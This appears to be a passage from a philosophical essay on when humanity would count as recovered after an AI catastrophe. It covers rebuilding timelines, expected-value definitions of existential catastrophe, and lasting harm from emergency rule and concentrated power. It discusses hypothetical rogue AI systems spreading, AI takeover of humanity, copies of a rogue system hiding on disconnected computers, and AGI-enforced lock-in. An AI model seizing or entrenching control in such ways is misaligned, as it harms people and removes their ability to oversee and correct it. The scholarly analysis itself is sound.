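In her draft on stagnation, she examined whether survivors would regain modern technology. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020, and when she later posted it, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely. In the draft, she estimated that a society of hunter-gatherers would take 100 to 3,700 years to recover, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She expected surviving tools, books and skills to make industrialization 3 to 90 times faster than it was the first time.

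The draft also puts the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%, but this is the chance that humanity avoids natural extinction for as long as rebuilding takes. Rodriguez uses a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, which gives humanity about a 99.99% chance of surviving 100 years and a chance above 95% of surviving tens of thousands of years. The calculation assumes that people will rebuild if they survive long enough, so it isn't evidence that they would.

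Jehn breaks the journey into stages and uses a different kind of evidence for each.

| Stage | Evidence | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | Radiocarbon records of past population declines, and a review of early farming in the Near East | About 2,000 years, or 500 if the setback was incomplete |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | Histories of 23 regions from Seshat, a database of past societies | About 2,500 years |
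| Pre-industrial to industrial society | Share of workers employed in farming since 1300 | About 500 years |

Jehn estimates a total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept farming would skip the first stage, and those who kept organized states would skip the second as well. These estimates describe a typical success under favourable conditions, and Jehn is much less sure that each step would happen at all. Humans existed for some 200,000 years before any of them completed the sequence.

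The radiocarbon study behind the first stage found that most population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and that societies with more frequent declines recovered faster. Jehn suggests that modern civilization might recover slowly because it has had little practice. That extrapolates a long way from small prehistoric populations, which had much less to rebuild and no libraries to help them do it.

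Rodriguez's estimate is more hopeful than Jehn's largely because she expects the remains of the old world to help more. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years because it could borrow from countries that had already industrialized. Jehn expects survivors to lack this advantage, while Rodriguez assumes they would have part of it because they could study old engines and textbooks. Her view seems more plausible for the first few generations, while the books are legible and some people remember how things worked. As she says, recovery looks much harder once everyone who saw the old systems running has died.

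### How rebuilding could fail

Parfit assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would eventually repopulate the world. But the rapid population growth of the past few centuries is exceptional and might not happen again. If new technology depends on having many people to invent and use it, a small population might stay small and technologically backward. It could last a very long time and still produce only a tiny fraction of the future lives people once expected.

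Birth rates have fallen mostly as societies have become richer, so survivors living as farmers might well have large families again. The population would then grow, though it might stop growing once they became prosperous, possibly at a much lower number than before the catastrophe.

A more concrete worry is that survivors might lack fuel. The industrial revolution ran on coal that was easy to reach, and people have burned much of it. A reader who replied to Jehn argued that industrial farming uses around 13 calories of fossil energy for every calorie of food, so a society without cheap fuel might never industrialize. It is unclear whether charcoal could replace coal on the necessary scale. Metals are less of a problem because survivors could melt down what earlier generations refined.

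Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because of climate. Farming appeared in several separate regions after the last glacial period, when the climate became stable. If warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, it might stay that hard for hundreds of thousands of years, until temperatures returned to present levels.

History can't show how likely a second industrial revolution would be, because there has been only one. Some scholars think Rome or Song China came close, which would suggest that the necessary conditions are fairly common. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

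Survivors might also choose not to rebuild. Jehn notes that people could treat the ruins of a fallen civilization as a warning instead of a model. After an AI catastrophe, that reaction would be understandable, and it might extend to computers in general.

### What an AI catastrophe changes

An emergency shutdown could resemble Rodriguez's mildest catastrophe in leaving nearly every building standing, but the buildings would be less useful than they appear, since a water plant needs its control software and a hospital needs its records. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions may fail together when they share the same models and infrastructure. A country could then lose its hospitals, banks and food deliveries in the same week, with none of them able to help the others.

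The shutdown would also damage equipment. Metal sets solid in smelters that lose power for too long, and most large power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. Nuclear plants need power to keep their fuel cool. Each extra week without electricity could add to the repairs.

Leftover technology shortens the estimated recovery time from other catastrophes, such as a pandemic, but it might be unsafe to use after a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI. Survivors might have to leave computers off, and do without the manuals and designs stored on them, until they were sure that no copy of the system remained. Until then, they would rely heavily on paper libraries and machines old enough to run without software.

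Skills are harder to store than books. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 fit, trained and well-supplied members became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. She doesn't expect humanity to share their fate, because there are probably between 1 and 2 billion subsistence farmers, and she expects at least 10% of them to be able to carry on. These farmers make extinction less likely, but they can't restart a chemical plant, and perhaps nobody could if AI systems had been running the plants for 30 years.

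On the other hand, AI could make rebuilding much faster. Trustworthy systems that survived could teach lost skills, design replacement parts and do much of the work, giving survivors the kind of help China got from industrialized countries. None of the historical estimates accounts for this, so they may be far too long for a catastrophe that leaves some AI usable.

In the AI-run case, rebuilding might take only a few years. That society fairly clearly passes the functional test, because the hospitals treat people and the power stays on, whoever does the work. It would be a mistake to fail it on capacity just because machines supply that capacity, since its people's loss of control already counts against it under the first criterion.

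## When are humanity's long-term prospects restored?

The third criterion, restored prospects, requires the expected value of humanity's future to be about what it was before the catastrophe. Present conditions matter only through their effect on that future. A society in ruins can therefore have bright prospects, while one that has its hospitals, factories and schools back can still face a bleak future, for instance if nobody can ever remove its rulers.

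Philosophers have mostly discussed how humanity could lose its prospects, and they disagree about what there is to lose. Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe in terms of the destruction of potential. But Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that Ord deliberately doesn't specify how the set of possible futures determines that potential. Survivors would need to know this to work out what they have to recover.

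### A tyranny with a slight chance of escape

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage comes earlier, because once the regime is secure, something is bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, since it permanently destroys humanity's potential.

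They then change one detail, so that people have a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to say that the takeover is no longer an existential catastrophe, since we should try to prevent it for the same reasons as any other. But if we still call it one and people do escape, we have to say that a permanent loss came to an end.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential isn't all or nothing. They redefine an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The takeover qualifies even though humanity might still escape, because it makes a good future much less likely. If the chance of escape later disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of the little expected value that remained.

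If people escape instead, expected value rises again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises it an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have made the Earth's future far more valuable than one would expect of a lifeless planet.

### Three meanings of potential

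Greaves considers three things that "potential" might mean, and they have very different consequences for recovery.

Humanity's potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. If so, it can fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. Survivors who seemed to have restored their potential would never have lost it. Greaves doubts that potential in this sense would even fall, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. In principle, a freak quantum fluctuation could bring humanity back from extinction, atom by atom.

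Even without such far-fetched possibilities, this meaning gives the wrong answer in a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Because the best possible future is still as good as before, this meaning implies that humanity has lost none of its potential. That is a strange conclusion when nearly all the probability has moved from good futures to terrible ones.

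Potential could instead mean expected value, which accounts for those probabilities. Greaves prefers this meaning, though she thinks it would be clearer to drop the word "potential" and talk about expected value directly.

Her remaining candidate is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This fits how we often speak of people having potential they aren't using, but Greaves rejects it because many of the futures that worry researchers are bad due to people not acting well. In the emergency-rule case, the government could step down tomorrow. If we assume it will because that is the best thing to do, the survivors' prospects look excellent even while they remain under its rule. This measure might still help survivors see how much of their loss they could repair by behaving better, but not whether they have repaired it.

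All three meanings look forward from a given moment. Greaves also considers it reasonable to judge a catastrophe by the value humanity actually ends up losing. But then survivors couldn't be sure they had recovered until history was over. This approach also has the odd result that helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe, because it might change who meets whom, and so who is born, and a century later one of those people might become a permanent world dictator.

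Using expected value avoids this, but restored prospects then don't guarantee a good outcome, because survivors could have prospects as good as before and still be unlucky.

### How much is lost, and how much comes back

Greaves makes "a large fraction" precise with a threshold, α. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after the event) > α × [E(before) − E(after extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and extinction means that humanity dies out immediately but painlessly. She suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. The vagueness doesn't trouble her, because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

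To see how this works, put extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could have at 1. Suppose that prospects before a catastrophe stand at 0.6, which could mean a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Then AI systems take over. There is a 1% chance that people will escape and return to 0.6, and otherwise the future will be worth 0.02. Prospects after the takeover are

0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.026

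Humanity has lost about 96% of its prospects, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. The best possible future is still worth 1, because people who escaped would have all their old options again.

| What happens | Expected value of the future | Share of earlier prospects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 0.6 | None |
| Takeover, with a 1% chance of escape | 0.026 | 96% |
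| The chance of escape disappears | 0.02 | 97% |
| People escape, but with worse prospects than before | 0.4 | 33% |
| People escape and regain all their prospects | 0.6 | None |

In this example, losing the chance of escape would not be a second existential catastrophe, because prospects would fall from 0.026 to 0.02, a loss of less than a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and Ord get a different result because they imagine a regime under which escape accounts for most of the remaining value. If life under the machines were worth only 0.001, prospects after the takeover would be about 0.007, and losing the chance of escape would destroy roughly 86% of that.

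A full escape multiplies the survivors' prospects by about 23, so it is clearly an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves likes describing the whole story as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. That description explains why people should have tried almost anything to prevent the takeover, even though its effects turned out far milder than they had reason to expect.

A partial escape to 0.4 also counts as an existential eucatastrophe, because prospects rise about fifteenfold. But a third of what humanity had before is still missing, so by the third criterion the survivors haven't recovered. An enormous improvement on the aftermath can still leave people well short of where they started. (How to score such people is a further question, and it depends partly on where one sets α.)

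Whether the missing third matters much is disputed. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, quotes remarks in which Bostrom suggested that the idea of existential risk works best if likely futures are mostly either very good or very bad, and that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best one over time. If so, there would be few middling futures, and prospects of 0.4 would mean roughly a 40% chance of a great future.

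The paper argues that the value of the future probably varies continuously. Different groups might divide up the resources of space and use them well or badly. A dictator might work out what was morally best and not care. The paper's main example is a world government that would cut the risk of terrorists causing extinction from 1% to 0%, but would make civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving civilization is worth 1 without the government, forming the government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone who only wanted to prevent existential catastrophes would form it anyway.

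An emergency government that stayed in power to prevent another AI disaster could make the same mistake, removing a small risk but causing a larger, lasting loss. Even a loss too small to be an existential catastrophe can keep humanity's prospects from returning to about what they were before the catastrophe.

Expected value also treats a 40% chance of the best future as equal to a guaranteed future worth 40% as much, which many people would deny. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy, free people and a thriving natural world. Intuitively, no better future would justify giving this up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% risk of extinction. Greaves lets anyone with a different theory of choice under uncertainty substitute their own measure. They would then have to use it both before and after the catastrophe.

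### Lasting losses and passing ones

Greaves uses an admittedly unrealistic case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering", to test whether a catastrophe must do permanent damage to count as existential. In it, a powerful sadist creates more people this century than one would expect to live from 2200 onwards, and all of them live in constant torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

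A disaster from which humanity later recovers can still reduce the expected value of the future as much as extinction would, if it has enough victims. A definition based only on expected value so has to count it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves sees reason to exclude such cases because the disasters researchers worry about lower the value of the whole remaining future, with no recovery at a fixed date. Her preferred definition therefore requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value.

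By "permanent", Greaves means that the loss extends across the rest of humanity's possible future, and she mentions irreversibility as a separate condition that one could add. If a takeover leaves a 1% chance of escape, people should expect less of every century to come from that day on. The loss is permanent in her sense, but an escape could still reverse it, so the puzzle about escaping from a permanent loss need not return.

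The sadist case also shows that the third criterion, restored prospects, counts only the value still to come. Humanity's prospects were restored in 2200 because nothing was missing from the future after that date. The victims' suffering doesn't affect that verdict, even though the total value of the future, counted from before the sadist arrived, will always be lower. Likewise, survivors in the shutdown case could have excellent prospects although a large part of the population had died. It would be a bad mistake to treat those prospects as evidence that the catastrophe had done no lasting harm.

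Prospects could return before rebuilding begins. Suppose that survivors in the shutdown case have a 95% chance of eventually getting back to a future worth 0.6, and would otherwise die out. Their prospects are then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, only 5% below the original 0.6, while industry is still at a tenth of its former output. Rebuilding would be a huge achievement, but it would raise their prospects by only 0.03, because the 0.57 already includes the 95% chance that they rebuild.

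Recovery could take centuries, but Bostrom argues that even a delay of several million years is "brief" if humanity eventually puts the resources of space to good use. Jehn's estimate of 5,000 years for a return to industrial society is 0.0005% of the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable. On these figures, the delay hardly matters unless it makes failure more likely, for example by giving civilization more time to collapse again. The people living through those 5,000 years might disagree, but their lives, though counted, are a tiny part of the total.

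### The risk that was already there

Humanity's long-term prospects just before an AI catastrophe already reflected the risk that it would happen, so "what they were before" is harder to define than it seems.

Take the starting figure of 0.6 again, but suppose that it came from a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe. If people avoided the catastrophe, their prospects would be 0.78, and if they didn't, prospects would be 0.06:

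0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.6

The catastrophe then happens. If survivors recover to 0.6, their prospects are as good as people's were just before it, but still well below the 0.78 they would have had if the danger had passed harmlessly.

Suppose the survivors neutralize the rogue system, learn to build safer ones and raise their prospects to 0.7. Their prospects are better than on the eve of the catastrophe, because they have overcome a danger that people still faced then. But they are worse off than if the catastrophe had never happened, and that is the comparison that determines whether it was good for humanity.

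For the third criterion, prospects on the eve of the catastrophe seem the right baseline. People then had only a 75% chance of reaching 0.78, so it would be too demanding to require survivors to regain that level. The 0.78 figure is the right one for calculating what was lost in the catastrophe.

But this baseline can be far too easy to meet. If the chance of catastrophe had been 95%, prospects just before it would have been only about 0.096. The catastrophe would reduce them to 0.06, a loss of less than 40%, which would not be existential even with α at 50%. Survivors who got back to 0.1 would have fully restored their prospects.

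Greaves accepts the first half of this result. If an event is already almost certain, its occurrence changes little, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, whereas avoiding it would count as an existential eucatastrophe. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, suggests that a definition of "unrecoverable" based on probability might already apply to humanity, because our prospects are so poor on some estimates of extinction risk. If so, restored prospects would show only that survivors' prospects were no worse than ours are now.

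One way to avoid this is to use an earlier baseline. If companies spent ten years building ever more dangerous systems, humanity's prospects fell throughout that decade, and survivors could compare their prospects with those at its start instead of those on the last day before the disaster. This would treat the reckless decade as part of the catastrophe, which is often how people think about the lead-up to wars and financial crises.

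Whatever date survivors choose as their baseline, they have to keep it fixed. Greaves discusses a hypothetical tyranny that begins in 2010 and that everyone knows from the start is permanent. By 2023, all sensible estimates of the future already take the tyranny into account, so it no longer seems to reduce expected value. She suggests that the tyranny was an existential catastrophe relative to what people knew before it began. Similarly, survivors who kept updating their baseline would eventually conclude that they had nothing to recover from.

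They also need to decide whose knowledge to use. Bostrom defines probability by what an ideally reasonable observer should believe on the evidence currently available, so the seriousness of a risk changes as evidence comes in. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities instead. In an online discussion of their paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, readers worried that merely discovering a comet on course for Earth would count as an existential catastrophe, because expected value would drop. A reply on the paper's behalf said that it specified objective probabilities to prevent this, and suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed, though not perfectly.

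An AI catastrophe would surely teach survivors something about how dangerous AI had been. If they concluded that the earlier chance of catastrophe was 50%, they would lower their estimate of humanity's prospects on the eve of the catastrophe from 0.6 to 0.42. Survivors with prospects of 0.45 would then have recovered by the revised figure but not by the original one. It seems fairer to judge prospects at both dates by what survivors know now. Otherwise they could fail to recover only because they had learned that the earlier risk was higher than people thought. Even the best evidence may mislead them, as in Greaves's case of a tyranny that only its rulers know is permanent.

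### Whose prospects count?

"Humanity" in these definitions usually covers more than human beings. Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and a culture that builds on itself. It need not be a catastrophe if people evolve or alter themselves into another species, and he thinks that permanently ruling out such changes might be one.

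Greaves agrees that species membership isn't what matters. She thinks people are special among the Earth's present species because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and enough intelligence to greatly increase both population and living standards. If an AI with those properties replaced humanity, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The same might be true of an AI without feelings, provided it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

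Whether a world run by AI counts as a recovery could depend on whose prospects are counted. Suppose the AI systems are conscious, enjoy their existence and spread across the galaxy, while a small human population lives comfortably on Earth under their rule. Prospects might be better than before the takeover if we count all Earth-originating intelligent life, but dismal if we count only people and their descendants.

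Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about human beings. If we value their capacity for happiness, happy machines could carry on what matters, but someone who values human relationships and traditions might think that very little had survived. In a passage quoted in the comments on Arepo's post, Ord says he focuses on people because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral arguments. If they fail, he argues, that capacity to push towards what is best disappears. He would include any new moral agents that people gave rise to.

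"Recovery" normally implies that whoever suffered the loss gets something back. In the AI-run case, if all the value goes to the systems that defeated them, people get nothing back and could reasonably object if those systems declared humanity's prospects restored. If later generations had instead freely chosen to become something else, the beings who flourished would be continuing the survivors' own future. Since an impartial observer may still be right to count every being that can flourish, it is probably best to estimate prospects twice, once for people and their chosen successors and once for all Earth-originating life, and to use the first estimate when asking about recovery.

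### The charge of utopianism

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions like these assume a contested picture of the good future. They call the outlook behind these definitions the techno-utopian approach and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring new, technologically enhanced forms of life. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the far future.

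Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they think it is risky and undemocratic to let a small, powerful minority define what everyone stands to lose. Most people would probably find it bizarre that Bostrom's classification puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

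Arepo complains, with some justification, that people use "recovery" for anything from regaining industry to having a space programme. He proposes that the important question after a catastrophe is whether civilization would reach the stars, not whether it could reinvent the iPhone. But someone who cares most about freedom or equality might consider the survivors fully recovered even if they did neither.

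The formula could be defended as neutral, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord let "value" refer to whatever we care about, so an egalitarian can put in egalitarian values. Cremer and Kemp answer that writers who leave value undefined tend to rely on their own values without saying so, which makes those values harder to challenge. They note that *The Precipice* treats a permanent return to life without farming as a loss of potential but doesn't explain why farming is needed for a good future.

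Ord would postpone deciding what kind of future is best. He thinks humanity should first reduce the dangers it faces and then work out the answer during a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp think this order is wrong, because people can't identify threats to their potential before they know what that potential is. Choices about safety also involve values from the start. For example, constant surveillance of everyone might prevent some catastrophes, but some people would consider it a catastrophe itself.

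Bostrom has a better reply, which doesn't assume a particular utopia. He argues that because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognize it and to steer the future accordingly. This gives people with very different ideals a reason to want many of the same things. It also explains why the emergency-rule case is a serious loss for almost anyone outside the government, since a permanent regime stops them from acting on what they later learn about value. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and they suggest that researchers begin by identifying dystopias that would be bad under most theories of value.

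So survivors could estimate their prospects under several sets of values and look for agreement. They might well agree about the emergency-rule case, but they would disagree about the ban case. Someone who hopes for vast numbers of flourishing lives across the galaxy might think the ban had reduced prospects from 0.6 to 0.1. Someone who wants a free and fair society on Earth might put them at 0.65, because the ban removes the greatest threat to it. No calculation can settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

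Keeping options open doesn't settle the question either, because survivors who can still build advanced AI still face its dangers. Cremer and Kemp are right that deciding which options are worth their risks requires a view about what is valuable. But much of the conflict in the ban case arises because the ban is permanent. If later generations could lift it after careful thought, survivors would have most of the safety that one side wants, and the other side would still have a chance at the future it hopes for.

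## What if the survivors keep worse values or institutions?

Survivors might bring AI back under human control, get their hospitals and power stations running, and still live in a crueller or less free society than the one they lost. The extreme case is Bostrom's flawed realization, in which a civilization has mature technology but is permanently flawed. Milder cases could easily be mistaken for recovery, because nothing visible would be missing.

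How much a change for the worse matters to long-term prospects depends largely on how long it lasts. Take the earlier figure of 0.6 for prospects before the catastrophe, and suppose that permanently worse values would halve the value of the future. If there is a 20% chance that the bad values become permanent, and survivors otherwise get back to 0.6, their prospects are

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

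If the chance is 90%, prospects drop to 0.33.

### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord sorts lasting dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on everyone else. The EA Forum entry on dystopias gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional example and North Korea as a real one, though North Korea is only one country.

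An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody wants but that no one can escape alone. In a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it continues because the others would kill the first person to stop. Survivors of an AI catastrophe could end up in a similar situation if each regional government kept martial law and military AI only because its neighbours did.

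Most people living in a desired dystopia approve of it. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds where people never recognise some major injustice and worlds locked into a single fundamentalist religion.

One society could pass through more than one kind. An emergency government might start with wide support, stay in power by force when that support fades, and then teach the next generation to be grateful for it.

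### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Emergency powers let a government act without waiting for parliament, which could save many lives while a rogue system is spreading. But the people who would lose those powers when the emergency ends often have the most say over when that happens.

Hungary shows how this can happen. In 2020 Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" because of the coronavirus, which let it pass decrees without parliament's approval. A minister predicted that Hungary would end its special powers sooner than most European countries. In 2022 the government gave the war in Ukraine as its new reason, and it governed for a full four-year term under emergency rules, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). It also used the powers for matters that had little to do with either crisis. In February 2026, for example,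 it issued a decree that halted court cases over payments local governments must make to the state, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old*.

The opposition then won an election, but it couldn't simply let the emergency lapse, because about 160 emergency decrees would have become invalid at once. The incoming prime minister, Péter Magyar, asked the outgoing government for a few more weeks of emergency rule. The outgoing government didn't extend it, so the new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law at its first sitting. They included benign measures such as help for farmers and price caps, but people had come to depend on rules that existed only because of the emergency. Survivors of an AI catastrophe might depend on such rules for their food rations and their rights to salvaged machinery, so even committed opponents of emergency rule could need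 years to dismantle it.

Hungary is one country, and its voters could still remove the government. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a 4% chance of erosion in an ordinary year would become 7% in an emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), also covered 60 democracies over the same period but put the increase at 59%, so the exact figure probably depends on how the data are analyzed.

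The earlier version compares an emergency to a fever because it can be both a symptom of democratic decline and a cause of further decline. A leader who already wants to weaken a democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, so part of the 75% may reflect which leaders declare emergencies rather than the effects of emergency powers. None of the emergencies was on the scale of a global catastrophe. A larger threat might justify stronger powers for longer, but it might also leave a government too weak to use them.

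The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* compares how states of emergency contributed to democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Turkey declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016. During the next two years, the government purged the courts and universities, closed media outlets and replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new constitution still allowed the president to govern by decree. The comparison covers only countries whose democracies had declined, so it can't show how often emergencies lead to such decline. The paper notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

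Repealing the emergency laws may not be enough. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might damage a democracy: emergency powers, a larger repressive state, and populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two are the most dangerous. Survivors who repealed every emergency law might still have the surveillance network, the informers and the habit of calling critics traitors.

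An AI catastrophe would also make it unusually hard to say when the danger had passed. Wars can end with a surrender, but a government could claim indefinitely, and perhaps correctly, that a copy of the rogue system might remain on a disconnected computer. A law that makes emergency powers expire unless parliament renews them would help only if parliament were willing to refuse. Hungary's parliament, where the governing parties had a majority, kept extending the government's emergency powers.

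### Who owns what is left

Power can also become concentrated without an emergency law. Suppose a shutdown ruins most of the world's data centres and chip factories, but one company's equipment survives. Every hospital, farm and grid operator that wants AI to help it rebuild has to get it from that company, which can ask for land or legal immunity as well as money. Nobody can compete with the company until someone makes new chips, and by then it may own the mines and power stations that a chip factory needs.

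To turn this wealth into political rule, the owners would need to overcome resistance. Would-be dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, and some have failed to get it. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and ordered the army to seize parliament. The attempt failed overnight because the public mobilized, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about automated forces implies that machines built to obey one person would remove the obstacle of hesitant security forces.

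Forethought has argued that AI-enabled coups are a realistic possibility. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, whose author now works at Forethought, agrees but calls the conclusion unsurprising, since it would be odd to assume that AI would be no use in a coup. A catastrophe could make such a coup easier by weakening the states and rival companies that might have prevented it.

Such an arrangement could have effects long after people got rid of it. From 1573 to 1812, a Spanish forced-labour system called the mita made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares districts on either side of part of its boundary in southern Peru. The land and the ethnic make-up of the population are similar on both sides, and records from just before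 the mita began show no difference in taxes or population. The mita therefore probably caused the later differences. Almost two centuries after its abolition, household consumption in the mita districts was about 25% lower, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

The forced labour had ended long before, but it had changed who owned land and where roads were built. In mita districts, Spanish officials limited the growth of haciendas, large estates with their own workers, because the estates would have competed with the mines for labour. After the mita ended, Peru's government abolished communal landholding in those districts without giving peasants land titles they could enforce. Confiscations and rebellions followed. Outside the mita area, landowners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built, and small farmers still use those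 roads.

The districts with powerful landowners ended up better off, which is evidence against the view that concentrated ownership is always the worst outcome. Dell doubts that ordinary Peruvians would have done better with more equal landholding at the start, because the state didn't protect small farmers. But the landowners needed local workers and access to markets. The owner of a fully automated economy might need neither, and so have less reason to build anything that other people could use.

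The mita is good evidence that this kind of damage can last for centuries, but one institution in one region can't show how often that happens. Lasting damage also isn't necessarily locked in. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about AI and lock-in, uses "lock-in" for any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer, which might cover the poverty of the mita districts. Lock-in in the stricter sense leaves people with almost no way to change things, but land titles and roads could presumably have reduced the districts' poverty at any point.

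### How fear might change people's values

For *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand and colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations about how strict their country's social norms were. A "tight" culture has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them. After allowing for national wealth, they found that tighter countries had faced more territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more natural disasters (0.47). Tighter countries were also more autocratic (0.47), and fewer of their people signed petitions or joined demonstrations.

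Gelfand and colleagues argue that people facing a serious threat need to coordinate, so they set strict rules and punish those who break them. Schools, courts and the media then reinforce the rules, and people who grow up with them become more cautious and dutiful. In a society recovering from an AI catastrophe, this could make an emergency government harder to remove, because protesting would seem shameful as well as risky.

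But the survey can't show that threats cause strictness, and Gelfand and colleagues expect each to affect the other. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in strictness between countries. Ukraine, which lost millions of people to famine and war in the twentieth century, was the loosest country in the study, while Norway was the sixth tightest. Strict norms may also have benefits, as tighter countries had lower rates of murder and burglary.

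Research on war is partial evidence against this worry. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reanalysed data from 16 studies and found that people who had experienced more wartime violence were more cooperative afterwards. The average effect was small, at 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations on a combined index, but it did not appear to fade with time. In Sierra Leone, people from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings.

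Most of this extra kindness seems to go to people's own group. In experimental games, many of which involved sharing money with a stranger, exposure to violence made people about 0.25 standard deviations more generous or cooperative towards members of their own group, such as their village or school class. The effect towards outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. In Tajikistan, where the civil war had often set neighbours against each other, exposure to violence reduced trust even within villages.

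After an AI catastrophe, how survivors treated other people could depend a lot on whom they blamed. If they saw the AI as an enemy of all humanity, they might treat everyone as part of their own group. If they blamed a particular country or the engineers who built the system, they might cooperate with each other against those people. Some societies could become both stricter and more generous. For example, the same neighbours might run a soup kitchen and report anyone who kept an unregistered computer.

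These studies compare people who suffered more violence with people in the same society who suffered less. As Bauer and colleagues acknowledge, such comparisons can't show what a war did to society as a whole. This gap is serious here because a global catastrophe would affect nearly everyone.

### What could make bad values permanent

People have often escaped bad institutions because rulers died or were defeated by rivals, or because children disagreed with their parents. During India's emergency in the 1970s, the government changed the constitution to limit the courts' power to review emergency declarations, but India later reversed the change. A bad order can become permanent only if something stops people from replacing or reforming it.

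The philosopher William MacAskill suggests, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that several things could make bad values or institutions persist. They include a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings, and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Rulers might set up an AGI-enforced institution by training AI systems to follow a fixed set of laws, then putting them in charge of the police, the courts and the training of later systems. If one system began to interpret the laws differently, the others could replace it with a stored copy of the original. The institution would continue after the rulers died, because no human successor would have the power to change it.

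MacAskill isn't very confident that any of this will happen. Still, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose the future will be worth either 1 or 0, with an even chance of each. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If this century's events moved the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%, the remaining variance would be 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17, which is a third less. On this estimate, events this century would greatly affect the future's value without settling it.

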